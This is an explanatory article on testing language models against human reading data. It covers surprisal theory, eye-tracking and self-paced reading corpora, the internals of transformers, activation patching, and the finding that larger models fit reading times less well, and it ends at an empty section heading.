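# Human reading times, eye movements and brain potentials as tests of how language models process text

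## Human reading measures and claims about a model's internals

For decades, psycholinguists have measured how long people spend on each word of a text, when their eyes jump back to an earlier word, and how the voltage on their scalp changes as they read. At each word, language models (the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT) assign a probability to every word that could come next, so researchers can compare the human and model data word by word. At first they did this mainly to learn about people. More recently, some have used the human data to make claims about the models, including about the computation inside them.

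*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* by Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) uses the example "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Up to "dog", most readers assume that the hiker came across an animal. The word "was" shows instead that the hiker found *that* the dog was good company. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning suggests a structure that a later word rules out. An eye tracker records how many milliseconds a person's eyes stay on "was" and whether they then move on or go back. A researcher testing a language model gets one probability for "was", calculated only from "The hiker found the dog". If the model's files are public, the researcher can also record every intermediate number in that calculation, which nobody can do for a person.

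Reading times are measured in milliseconds, while a language model gives each word a probability. The model goes through the same number of steps for every word, so it doesn't slow down at some words as a reader does. Researchers usually convert the probability into surprisal, its negative logarithm (a word with a chance of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits), then assume a rule that turns bits into milliseconds, for instance that reading time grows in proportion to surprisal. Such a rule is called a linking hypothesis, and every comparison between models and readers depends on one, whether or not it is stated.

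### What the human measures record

When people read, their eyes rest on one point (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade), taking in very little during the jump. Most eye-tracking measures add up fixations in different ways. Suppose a reader's eyes land on "was" for 220 milliseconds, shift within the word and stay another 90, jump back to "found" for 200, move to "dog" for 180, return to "was" for 150 and then go on to "a". The first fixation duration for "was" is 220 milliseconds. Gaze duration, the total time on the word before the eyes first leave it, is 310. Go-past time, which runs from the first landing on the word until the eyes move beyond it and includes any rereading, is 840. The trial also counts as a regression out of "was" because the first visit ended with a backward jump. The regression measure for a word is the share of first visits that end this way.

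First fixation and gaze duration are early measures. They are shorter for common and predictable words, and researchers take them to reflect mostly word recognition. Regressions and go-past time are later measures and seem to reflect trouble fitting the word into the sentence. The measures don't separate these processes fully, since about 10 to 15 per cent of eye movements go backward even in ordinary reading, and an average gaze duration mixes trials in which the reader then moved on with trials in which the reader then looked back. Timkey and colleagues split the trials by whether the eyes left the word forward or backward, because the usual averages hide much of the difference between the two kinds of trial.

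Eye trackers are precise, but the measures used in an analysis also depend on how researchers process the raw data. The tracker records screen coordinates, on some machines a thousand times per second. Software groups these into fixations, based on either how close together they are or how slowly the eye is moving, and then assigns each fixation to a word. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of the available datasets, point out that a minimum fixation length of 50 milliseconds gives different word-level results from a minimum of 150. Researchers also remove some fixations before analysis. For the Dundee corpus of newspaper reading, *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* discards fixations that follow a jump of more than 20 words, are interrupted by a blink, or fall on words next to the edge of a line,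 sentence or screen.

Self-paced reading is cheaper than eye tracking. Dashes cover the text, each key press uncovers the next word and hides the last, and the computer records the time between presses. The method works over the internet, where Futrell, Gibson and colleagues (2020) recruited readers for *The Natural Stories corpus*. But the reader cannot look back, so a single time includes recognition, integration, any repair and the finger movement. Readers also press the key before they have finished processing a word, so part of the slowdown caused by "was" may appear only at "a" or "delightful". This delayed effect is called spillover, and it also occurs in eye-tracking data.

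The Maze task removes most of the spillover that occurs when difficulty with one word slows reading of the words after it. At each step the reader sees two words and has to choose the one that continues the sentence. Choosing correctly requires making some sense of the sentence so far. Boyce and Levy (2023) found in *A-maze of Natural Stories* that Maze times closely follow the properties of the current word, with little carried over from earlier ones. The drawback is that people do not normally read this way.

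Electrodes on the scalp record brain potentials. The N400 is a negative deflection that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it grows when the word's meaning is unexpected or hard to connect with the context. The P600 is a positive deflection that starts at about 600 milliseconds, which researchers associate with ungrammatical words, garden-path sentences and some failures of interpretation. Both are small compared with the brain's background activity and the electrical traces of blinks, so researchers can learn almost nothing from one person reading one word once, and they average over many trials.

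Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that the eyes typically reach the next word within about 200 milliseconds, before the N400 brain potential peaks. Gaze duration may therefore miss the difficulty that the N400 reflects, and a model quantity that fits one measure may not fit the other.

### The main English corpora

Some experiments use sentences built in pairs, such as the hiker sentence with and without "that". Naturalistic reading studies instead use stories, news or encyclopedia articles, which show how well a theory does across a whole text but contain few of the constructions on which theories disagree. Futrell and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by editing rare constructions into ten otherwise ordinary texts. In the table below, the counts for Natural Stories and Dundee come from Futrell and colleagues.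 The other counts come from *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026), which reanalysed most of these corpora.

| Corpus | Text | Method | Readers | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | 10 edited stories and articles | self-paced reading (Maze times also exist) | 181 | 10,245 |
| Dundee | newspaper articles | eye tracking | 10 | 51,501 |
| Provo | 55 short passages | eye tracking | 84 | 2,745 |
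| GECO | one Agatha Christie novel | eye tracking | 14 | 54,362 |
| OneStop | 30 Guardian articles, two versions each | eye tracking | 180 | 35,188 |
| MECO, English part | 12 encyclopedic texts | eye tracking | 46 | 2,107 |
| UCL, self-paced | 361 sentences from novels | self-paced reading | 62 | 4,957 |
| UCL, eye tracking | 205 of the same sentences | eye tracking | 37 | 1,931 |
| ZuCo 1.0 | 300 Wikipedia sentences | eye tracking and brain potentials | 12 | 6,588 |

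Some of these rows cover only part of a larger project. OneStop has 360 readers, according to *Déjà Vu?* (2025), but the table counts only the half in the ordinary reading condition. *The Copenhagen Corpus of Eye Tracking Recordings from Natural Reading* (2022) reports 580 readers in 13 languages for MECO, which has grown since. The UCL sentences also have brain recordings.

The totals somewhat overstate how much data there is for each word, because people skip words and, in OneStop, each person reads only a third of the articles, in one of the two versions. In Riccio and Maturo's analysis, the median word had 84 readers in Natural Stories and 49 in Provo, but 14 in OneStop and 7 in GECO. The effects are also small. When Futrell and colleagues predicted self-paced times from word length alone, each extra letter added about 4 milliseconds, in data that included times from 100 to 3,000 milliseconds.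 Timkey and colleagues tested 368 readers on purpose-built garden-path sentences and estimated an average slowdown of 17 milliseconds at the disambiguating word (95 per cent interval 6 to 27) in trials where the eyes moved on. A corpus with a dozen readers can support statements about averages over thousands of words, but not fine distinctions about single words.

### What a transformer computes at each word

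Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 that reading researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest. The vector that the model holds for a position after a given layer is the hidden state, and each layer works by adding to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, layer $\ell$ computes

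$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At every position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it. The weights sum to 1, and the head brings in information from each position in proportion to its weight. At "dog", for instance, a head might take information from "found". The layer's other step, a small network called an MLP, transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up their surprisals.

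Later words cannot change earlier hidden states. When the model processes "was" after "The hiker found the dog", it can use the earlier words' vectors through attention but cannot revise them. It therefore has no direct counterpart to a reader whose eyes return to "found" and who parses the sentence again. Because a hidden state is the sum of the input vector and everything the layers have added so far, researchers can also separate it into those parts and examine what each contributed.

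### Four kinds of claim

People make four different kinds of claim about what a model does with a sentence, and evidence for one kind may be useless for another.

The simplest kind of claim about a model concerns its output. An example is the claim that GPT-2 gives "was" a lower probability after "The hiker found the dog" than after "The hiker found that the dog". Running the model is enough to test this, and no human data could overturn the result.

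Claims about depth concern the layer at which a prediction forms. Riccio and Maturo use the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer, to convert the hidden state after every layer into next-word probabilities. They then locate the depth around which most of the change in a word's surprisal occurs. Two words can have the same final surprisal even if one was nearly settled in the early layers and the other kept changing until close to the last layer. Pooling eight sets of reading data, they found that people read the late-settling words more slowly.

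Other claims assign functions to components of the network. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one particular behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue the tokens A B C A B with C. In a small two-layer transformer, as Barez and colleagues recount, one attention head writes into each position which token came just before it. A head in the next layer, the induction head, then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, B, and finds C there.

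Claims of likeness say that the model works as people do, and Kuribayashi and colleagues make one in their title. Their evidence is that surprisal from the inner layers of large models fits human data at least as well as surprisal from small models. Earlier layers suit fast measures such as gaze duration, and later layers suit slower ones such as the N400. These results concern surprisal values calculated from each layer and don't establish that the model and the reader follow the same procedure. Kuribayashi and colleagues themselves borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and its physical form. A reader and a transformer might both estimate the next word using algorithms that have nothing in common. Even so, NSF's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, a public account of the work by Timkey and colleagues,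 notes that humanlike output makes it tempting to infer a humanlike mechanism.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) divides research on grammar in language models into three kinds. Behavioural studies examine outputs, probing studies test what information researchers can decode from hidden states, and interventional studies change the hidden states and measure the effect. Claims about depth often rest on decoding alone, but decoding a prediction from layer 8 does not establish that layers 9 to 12 use it.

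### Intervention and faithfulness

Interpretability researchers can test claims about depth and components without human subjects. They alter something inside the model and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. The most common version is activation patching, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes in a form that is easy to apply to the hiker example.

Take two prompts that differ in one word: "The hiker thought the dog" and "The hiker found the dog". After "thought", a word like "was" is a natural continuation, because nobody thinks a dog. Call this the clean prompt and the other the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its internal activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt but overwrites one piece, say the output of a single attention head, with the stored clean version. Everything downstream proceeds as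 usual. If that head carries the information that a clause is coming, the probability of "was" should rise towards its clean value. The faithfulness score gives the recovered share of the gap:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the output measure the researcher chooses. For example, if the log probability of "was" is −2 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and −5 in the patched run, the score is 3/6 = 1/2. To test a claim about depth, the researcher overwrites the hidden state after a particular layer instead of a head's output.

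To test a whole circuit, *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reverses this arrangement, keeping the clean activations inside the proposed circuit and replacing those everywhere else with activations from the other prompt. A score near 1 then means that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. The companion test disables the circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone, to see whether the behaviour needs the circuit. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both results with those for random sets of components of the same size, which is sensible because damage to almost any large part of a network will impair something.

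These scores are the best evidence available for such claims, but they have weaknesses. The choice of corrupted prompt largely determines which distinction the experiment tests, so replacing "found" with "saw" may mean testing a different one. When the clean and corrupted outputs are close together, the score's denominator approaches zero and the score can take almost any value. A component that normally produces the behaviour can also look dispensable because others take over when it is removed. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

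These formulas do not use human reading data. Deleting an attention head from GPT-2 would not change the reading times in the Dundee corpus. Two models with identical output probabilities also have identical surprisal at every word, even if their internals differ, so no reading experiment that uses only final surprisal could tell them apart. Claims that a model is like human readers need human data because they are partly about people. It is much less obvious what such data add to claims about depth and components, since researchers can open the model and intervene on it directly. If a number taken from inside a model improves the prediction of reading times, it has something in common with whatever slows readers down, but the similarity could be quite shallow. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* reports that even untrained networks, which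 have learned nothing about English, predict the Natural Stories reading times well above chance.

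## How a model's word probabilities are tested against reading times

Most comparisons between models and readers take their linking hypothesis from surprisal theory: the time a word takes to read grows in proportion to its surprisal. The theory is older than the models that researchers now test it with. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, used a parser, a program that finds every grammatical structure a string of words could have. The grammar's rules carry probabilities, so after each word the parser can add up the probabilities of all the structures that still fit. This sum is the prefix probability, $\alpha$. Each new word rules out some structures, and Hale took the ruling out to be the reader's work. The predicted difficulty of word $n$ is

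$$\log_2 \frac{\alpha_{n-1}}{\alpha_n},$$

which is the word's surprisal, since $\alpha_n/\alpha_{n-1}$ is the probability of word $n$ given the words before it.

Hale tested this on "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", which fits only if somebody raced the horse past the barn. Hale estimated the main rule probabilities from 500 sentences of newspaper text. "Fell" then had a surprisal of 5.9 bits, and no earlier word had more than 1. The parser keeps all analyses from the start and never goes back to repair one, so the predicted difficulty comes entirely from the probability lost at "fell".

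### Surprisal as a shift in belief

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same formula from a different starting point. In this account, a reader assigns probabilities to all the complete structures the sentence might have and revises them at each word. Levy stipulated that a word's difficulty is the size of this revision, given by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

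Write $P_k(T)$ for the belief in structure $T$ after $k$ words. A structure includes its own words, so if $T$ fits the first $k$ words, $P_k(T) = P(T)/P(w_1 \dots w_k)$. The next word eliminates the structures that don't contain it. For each one that survives,

$$\frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = \frac{P(w_1 \dots w_k)}{P(w_1 \dots w_{k+1})} = \frac{1}{P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k)}.$$

The ratio is the same for every survivor. It therefore comes out of the sum that defines relative entropy, and the remaining beliefs add up to 1:

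$$D(P_{k+1} \,\|\, P_k) = \sum_T P_{k+1}(T) \log \frac{P_{k+1}(T)}{P_k(T)} = -\log P(w_{k+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_k).$$

Suppose that after "The hiker found the dog" a reader assigns a total probability of 1/32 to the structures that continue with "was". Reading "was" rules out all the other structures and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 32, a shift of 5 bits. The shift is the same size regardless of how many structures remain or what they are made of.

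The proof requires the context outside the sentence to stay fixed while the reader takes in the word. If a picture of the hiker appeared beside the text at the same moment as "was", it could raise the probability of some surviving structures more than others, and the equality might fail. The proof also requires the reader to keep track of every structure with its proper weight, which someone who follows one analysis at a time does not do. The claim that reading time increases with the size of the shift is empirical and does not follow from the proof.

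### Why a straight line in bits?

If the time a word adds to reading is proportional to its surprisal, multiplying the word's probability by a given factor always changes reading time by the same amount. *Prediction in reading*, a review of the field, gives the example that going from a probability of 0.05 to 0.1 should help a reader as much as going from 0.5 to 1. The obvious alternative is that readers guess each word in advance and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they are wrong. Average reading time would then fall in a straight line as probability rises. It would hardly differ between a one-in-a-thousand word and a one-in-a-million word, because readers would almost never guess either correctly.

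Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, found a second route to the straight line in bits, and it does not involve belief about sentence structure at all. Suppose people process a word as $k$ small fragments, and that each fragment takes a time $f(p_i)$ depending on how predictable it was. Probabilities multiply while times add:

$$p_{\text{word}} = p_1 \times \dots \times p_k, \qquad \text{time} = f(p_1) + \dots + f(p_k).$$

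As the fragments get smaller, each $p_i$ approaches 1, and close to 1 any smooth $f$ is nearly a straight line in $\log p_i$. The total then approaches a constant times $-\log p_{\text{word}}$, almost regardless of $f$. A straight-line relationship between reading time and log probability is therefore evidence against simple guessing, but it doesn't establish that readers are revising a distribution over structures, because any process that speeds up for predictable input, in small enough steps, produces much the same line.

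### The standard test, step by step

Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) followed the usual procedure in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, using the OneStop recordings. They first ran each paragraph through a language model and computed each word's surprisal. If a model splits "delightful" into two tokens with probabilities 1/64 and 1/2, the word has a probability of 1/128 and a surprisal of 6 + 1 = 7 bits.

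They then excluded words that a reader had skipped, words with punctuation, words at the edges of paragraphs, and words with total reading times above three seconds or surprisals above 20 bits. This left 1,157,609 of the 2,532,799 data points.

A baseline regression predicted gaze duration from the length and frequency of the current word and, to allow for spillover, of the previous word. A second regression added the surprisal of both words. Both regressions were fitted on nine tenths of the data and scored on the remaining tenth, and this was repeated until every tenth had served as the test set. Testing on unseen data matters because an added predictor almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, even if it is pure noise.

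Each regression predicts a bell curve of possible times for a word, and its score is the logarithm of the curve's height at the time actually observed. The fit gain is the average difference in score:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log f(y_i \mid \text{baseline} + \text{surprisal}) - \log f(y_i \mid \text{baseline})\right].$$

Suppose a reader spends 250 milliseconds on a word, the baseline predicts 230, the regression that adds surprisal predicts 240, and both normal curves have a standard deviation of 100. The gain in log-likelihood for that word is $(20^2 - 10^2)/(2 \times 100^2) = 0.015$ nats. A positive average over all words means that surprisal carries information about reading times that length, frequency and spillover lack. The size of the gain depends on the baseline and on whether the researcher averages over readers first, so gains from studies that differ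 in either are not comparable.

Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found that reading time rises by about 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/128, such as "delightful" above, has a surprisal of 7 bits. At 3 milliseconds per bit, surprisal adds 9 milliseconds to the first word and 21 to the second, a difference of 12 (8 to 16 across the range of slopes). A word with a probability of 1/2,048 would take another 12. If readers were guessing instead, and the first drop in probability added 12 milliseconds, the second would add less than 1.

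In the Natural Stories data, three extra letters added about 12 milliseconds to self-paced reading times. If researchers left word length out of the baseline, they could easily mistake this length effect for an effect of word probability.

### The main evidence

Older studies estimated predictability with the cloze task, in which people complete an unfinished sentence and the researcher counts how many supply each word. With any realistic number of people, words with probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a million may both score zero, and the predictions of guessing and surprisal theory differ most for these improbable words. Smith and Levy avoided this problem by using a trigram model, which estimates a word's probability from the two words before it. They trained it on a large collection of British text and adjusted it for words that recur within a passage. They then applied it to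 166,522 gaze durations from the Dundee corpus and 51,552 self-paced reading times from 35 students, and fitted flexible curves whose shape was not fixed in advance.

Smith and Levy found that reading time was linear in log probability over six orders of magnitude. A change in a word's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 affected reading time as much as a change from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. When they added a squared term to test for curvature, its estimate was close to zero in both datasets, although the interval for self-paced reading was wide (−0.90 to 1.07). Nine of the ten Dundee readers showed the effect individually. In eye tracking, the slowdown began on the word itself and continued onto the next, while in self-paced reading it began one word later and lasted for three words. The total slowdown was nearly the same in both.

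The studies described so far used English. Wilcox and colleagues used eye-tracking data from MECO for eleven languages in five families, including Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Between 29 and 54 people per language read 12 encyclopedia-style articles, translated so that the content matched. Surprisal came from one large multilingual model and from small models trained on each language separately, some on only about 30 million tokens. Including surprisal improved the prediction of held-out reading times in all eleven languages, and adding contextual entropy improved it further in most of them. Contextual entropy is the average surprisal expected before the word appears, $-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$. Its effect suggests that readers adjust their pace in advance when the next word is hard to predict. Regressions that allowed a curved relationship between surprisal and reading time did no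 better than linear ones.

The treatment of skipped words affects the slopes. In the eleven-language study, Wilcox and colleagues counted a skipped word as zero milliseconds and then averaged over readers, whereas Smith and Levy left skipped words out. Part of the apparently faster reading of predictable words in the eleven-language study may therefore be more frequent skipping.

The most thorough test of the shape of the relationship between word probability and reading time is *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, by Cory Shain and colleagues (2024). They pooled six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points from self-paced reading, eye tracking and the Maze task. They took word probabilities from five models: a table of word-sequence counts, a probabilistic grammar, GPT-2 small, GPT-J and GPT-3. Their regression used a neural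 network that can learn almost any curve and any pattern of delay. They compared it with versions in which reading time had to be a linear function of probability, or of surprisal raised to the power 1/2, 3/4, 1, 4/3 or 2.

Plain probability predicted held-out reading times worse than every version based on surprisal. Among the restricted versions, the power of 1, a straight line in bits, did best overall, and the unrestricted curve was not significantly better. But the neighbouring powers came close, and the best power varied with the data and the language model. It was 4/3 for Natural Stories self-paced times and for surprisal from GPT-J, and 2 for surprisal from GPT-3. Shain and colleagues discount the GPT-J and GPT-3 results because both models fit the reading times worse than GPT-2 small did, and because GPT-3 may have seen the test texts in training, which would compress its highest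 surprisals. That is reasonable, though it means relying on the model that already fits best under a straight line. The results are strong evidence against simple guessing, but much weaker evidence that reading time rises in exact proportion to surprisal rather than along a gentle curve.

### Whose probabilities?

These tests all substitute the model's probabilities for the reader's, which nobody can observe directly. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) calls this a latent assumption of surprisal theory, since the theory concerns what a human reader expects. A poor fit may mean that the theory is wrong or that the model's probabilities differ from people's expectations. Wilcox's lecture slides, *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*, pose this as a dilemma about ungrammatical sentences, where surprisal predicts much smaller slowdowns than people show.

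Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested surprisal on rereading, using the OneStop data, in which every participant read two of the articles a second time. Surprisal computed as if the text were new still predicted second-reading times. When the researchers gave the model the first presentation as context, surprisal dropped almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times, even though this setup matched the readers' situation more closely. This is presumably because a transformer can copy a passage from its context word for word and people can't.

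Converting token probabilities into word probabilities also introduces errors. In GPT and Pythia models, the space before a word belongs to the word's first token, so the token for "dog" doesn't mark where the word ends. Its probability includes cases where the word continues, as in "dogged". Suppose the token has a probability of 1/8 and there is a 3/4 chance that a new word follows. The complete word "dog" then has a probability of 3/32 and a surprisal of about 3.4 bits, but the usual calculation gives 3 bits. The missing 0.4 bits are added to the next word's surprisal, which can distort estimates of spillover. The correction multiplies the token's probability by the chance that a new word begins after "dog" and divides by the chance that one begins after the previous word.

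At 3 milliseconds per bit, the difference in this example is little more than a millisecond. Gruteke Klein and colleagues credit the discovery to two 2024 papers, one by Pimentel and Meister and one by Oh and Schuler, and got very similar results after applying the correction. The error therefore seems minor for averages over a corpus. It could matter more in an experiment that depends on a few particular words, especially if they tend to come before punctuation or have common longer forms.

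Word frequency is a more serious problem. Surprisal splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(w \mid \text{context}) = -\log P(w) - \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{context})}{P(w)}.$$

Part of a word's surprisal reflects its rarity, which would slow readers in any sentence, and the rest depends on context. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, cite Opedal and colleagues (2024) for the finding that frequency alone explains much of surprisal's effect on reading time. They also found that in the Provo corpus, surprisal based on frequency alone, or on just one preceding word, correlated with most reading measures better than surprisal based on two, three or four preceding words. These correlations don't control for word length, and frequent words tend to be short, so some of frequency's success must be due to length.

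The standard test partly avoids this problem because its baseline already includes word frequency, so the gain in fit from adding surprisal reflects only what frequency can't explain. A positive gain therefore still means that context matters, provided the baseline captures the effect of frequency properly. But when a study reports how well surprisal alone predicts reading times, the result may overstate the role of context, since a large part of the success may come from word frequency, which can be counted without a model of context.

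### The causal bottleneck

Because the belief-shift proof holds for any kind of structure, Levy concluded that structures can influence difficulty only by changing the probability of the next word. This makes surprisal a causal bottleneck between representation and reading time. Two systems that assign the same probabilities to every word in every context predict the same difficulty, even if their mechanisms differ, as when one builds syntactic trees and the other looks up word sequences in a table.

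The fit gain from surprisal depends only on the probabilities a language model assigns to words, regardless of how the network computes them. A high fit gain therefore can't support the claim that the model tracks grammatical subjects, keeps several analyses open or has a circuit for relative clauses. Contextual entropy has the same limitation, because it too depends only on the output probabilities. If two models fit differently, they must differ somewhere inside, but the reading times don't show where.

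Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, found a pair of models that comes fairly close to this situation. They looked up the probabilities that GPT-2 small and a Pythia model of similar size gave to people's completions of 3,085 sentence beginnings. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. They then used the logit lens, a method that converts the hidden state after each layer directly into word probabilities. In GPT-2 the probability of the human completions changed sharply at the last layer, while in Pythia it rose gradually. Some of this contrast may come from the conversion, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, while Pythia uses two separate matrices. Even so, nobody could have predicted the difference from the final probabilities.

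Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that psychologists should stop treating models as interchangeable sources of surprisal. That follows for anyone who wants to explain how surprisal arises, but someone who accepts the bottleneck and only wants to predict reading times has no reason to care how a model computes its probabilities.

If the bottleneck held strictly for people, probabilities based on only the previous one or two words would not help predict reading times once full-context surprisal was taken into account. Levy discussed an early finding that reading times depend on a word's probability given just the word before it, which its discoverers took to mean that readers keep track of word pairs. Levy replied that almost any grammar with realistic probabilities would make a word's predictability depend on the word before it, so the correlation is little evidence of what readers store.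 *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) makes that reply harder to sustain. It reports that these local probabilities still predicted eye movements after the regression controlled for word frequency and for surprisal from a strong model using the full context.

A defender of the strict version can still answer that the model's full-context probability differs from the reader's and that the local statistics compensate for the difference. Reading times alone can't settle this, because we can't observe the reader's own probabilities. Shain and colleagues treat surprisal as one important cause of difficulty and don't defend the strict version. They list other causes that may act separately, including word frequency, the distance between grammatically related words, and garden paths.

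If the bottleneck is incomplete, a model's internal processing could in principle bear on reading times in ways surprisal doesn't capture. Researchers would then have to choose an internal quantity and specify how it relates to reading time. Riccio and Maturo attempted this by comparing words with equal final surprisal, and found that people read late-settling words more slowly. The added fit was small, 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, about a third of what contextual entropy added. With a measure of this kind, two models with identical output probabilities could make different predictions about reading times.

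## Why larger models predict ordinary reading less well

If people read predictable words faster, a language model that predicts text better should also predict reading times better. Studies supported this for several years. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) calculated surprisal with tables of word-sequence counts and with recurrent networks, an older type of model that compresses everything it has read into one fixed-size vector. The fit to reading times improved steadily as perplexity fell. Perplexity is the usual score for next-word prediction, and lower is better. It equals 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so a model that averages 5 bits per word has a perplexity of 32. Wilcox and colleagues (2020) and Merkx and Frank (2021) added small transformers and found the same trend.

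In 2022 Oh, Clark and Schuler found the opposite in a side analysis of the four sizes of GPT-2. The largest model predicted text best and reading times worst. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling.

### The reversal and the two-billion-token peak

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, extended the comparison to 17 models: four sizes of GPT-2, five of the GPT-Neo family and eight of OPT. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest 66 billion. The human data were 770,102 self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and 195,507 go-past times from Dundee. The researchers kept back half of these data for significance tests. In every family the smallest model gave the largest fit gain, and the gain shrank as the models grew. The trend was statistically significant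 in five of the six combinations of family and corpus, and narrowly missed significance in the sixth, GPT-2 on Natural Stories.

However, better prediction sometimes came with a better fit. OPT models predicted both text and reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size. The small networks from the 2020 study generally fitted reading times less well than any of these larger models. Oh and Schuler suspected that the fit improves with a model's accuracy up to a point and then declines, and that earlier researchers had seen only the improvement.

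The Pythia models can be used to test how the effect of model size changes during training, because their developers saved copies throughout. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) used eight of these models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens at each of 143,000 steps, or some 300 billion in total. On both corpora, surprisal from most of the models predicted reading times best after 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, and size made no systematic difference at that point. Larger models came to predict reading times less well than smaller ones only with further training, and by the end every increase in size made the fit worse.

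Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller networks, the largest equal in size to Pythia-70M. Among these, fit to reading times improved with size up to a network with two layers, three attention heads and vectors of 192 numbers, then worsened. When they plotted fit against the logarithm of perplexity, models of all sizes fell along a single curve that rose and then dropped. Fit therefore seems to depend on how well a model predicts the next word, whether that comes from more parameters or more training text. The exact position of the peak is less certain because the baseline regressions left out word frequency, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that including it could shift the peak.

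### Names and other rare words

To find which words cause the decline, Oh and Schuler reused their 17 models and labelled every word by part of speech, by whether it belonged to a name, and by its position in the sentence's structure. They looked for the category in which the regression's errors grew fastest as perplexity fell, set it aside and searched again. Names ranked at or near the top in both corpora and all three model families, followed closely by other nouns and adjectives. On such words, the largest model's surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, and the regressions underestimated reading times. For example, a large model assigns "Presley" a very high probability after "Elvis".

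Oh and Schuler also found that regressions with larger models had steeper slopes and predicted too much reading time for some function words, including modal verbs and conjunctions. A hypothetical example shows how a steeper slope can lead to this overprediction. Suppose readers slow down by 36 milliseconds at a surname and by 12 at "would", and a small model gives these words 12 and 4 bits of surprisal. A slope of 3 milliseconds per bit fits both. If a larger model gives the surname only 9 bits but leaves "would" at 4, the same slope predicts only 27 milliseconds for the surname. A slope of 4 fits the surname but predicts 16 milliseconds for "would", which is 4 too many.

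In 2024 Oh, Yue and Schuler traced inverse scaling to rare words in general, which larger models predict too well to match human reading times. This is the best-supported account of where the misfit lies, but it doesn't fully explain why a small model does better. Names take longer to read than common nouns partly because they call up associations, which has little to do with predictability. A small model's surprisal for names is high because it has learned too little to predict them, so part of its better fit to reading times might be coincidental.

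### Had the models already read the test texts?

Another possible explanation is data leakage. Many of the texts in reading corpora are on the internet, so a large model may have memorised them, as Shain and colleagues suspected of GPT-3. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) searched for the longest run of tokens that each passage in five English corpora shared with Pythia's training text and with an open reconstruction of GPT-2's. The only passages that appeared in full were some from the Provo corpus, most of them fewer than ten times among billions of tokens.

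The researchers then trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any passage. Larger models still fitted worse on all five corpora. When the researchers trained the models further on the reading texts, the larger models' fit worsened the most. Leakage therefore isn't the cause of inverse scaling, but it would exaggerate the effect where it occurred. This remains a concern for models whose training data are secret.

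Oh and colleagues also conclude that larger models predict rare words better because they learn richer associations between words, not because they memorise exact sequences. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The filter kept the test passages out of the training text, but the models could still have memorised names, idioms and short statements of fact, which fit within 11 tokens.

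### Perfect recall and repeated reading

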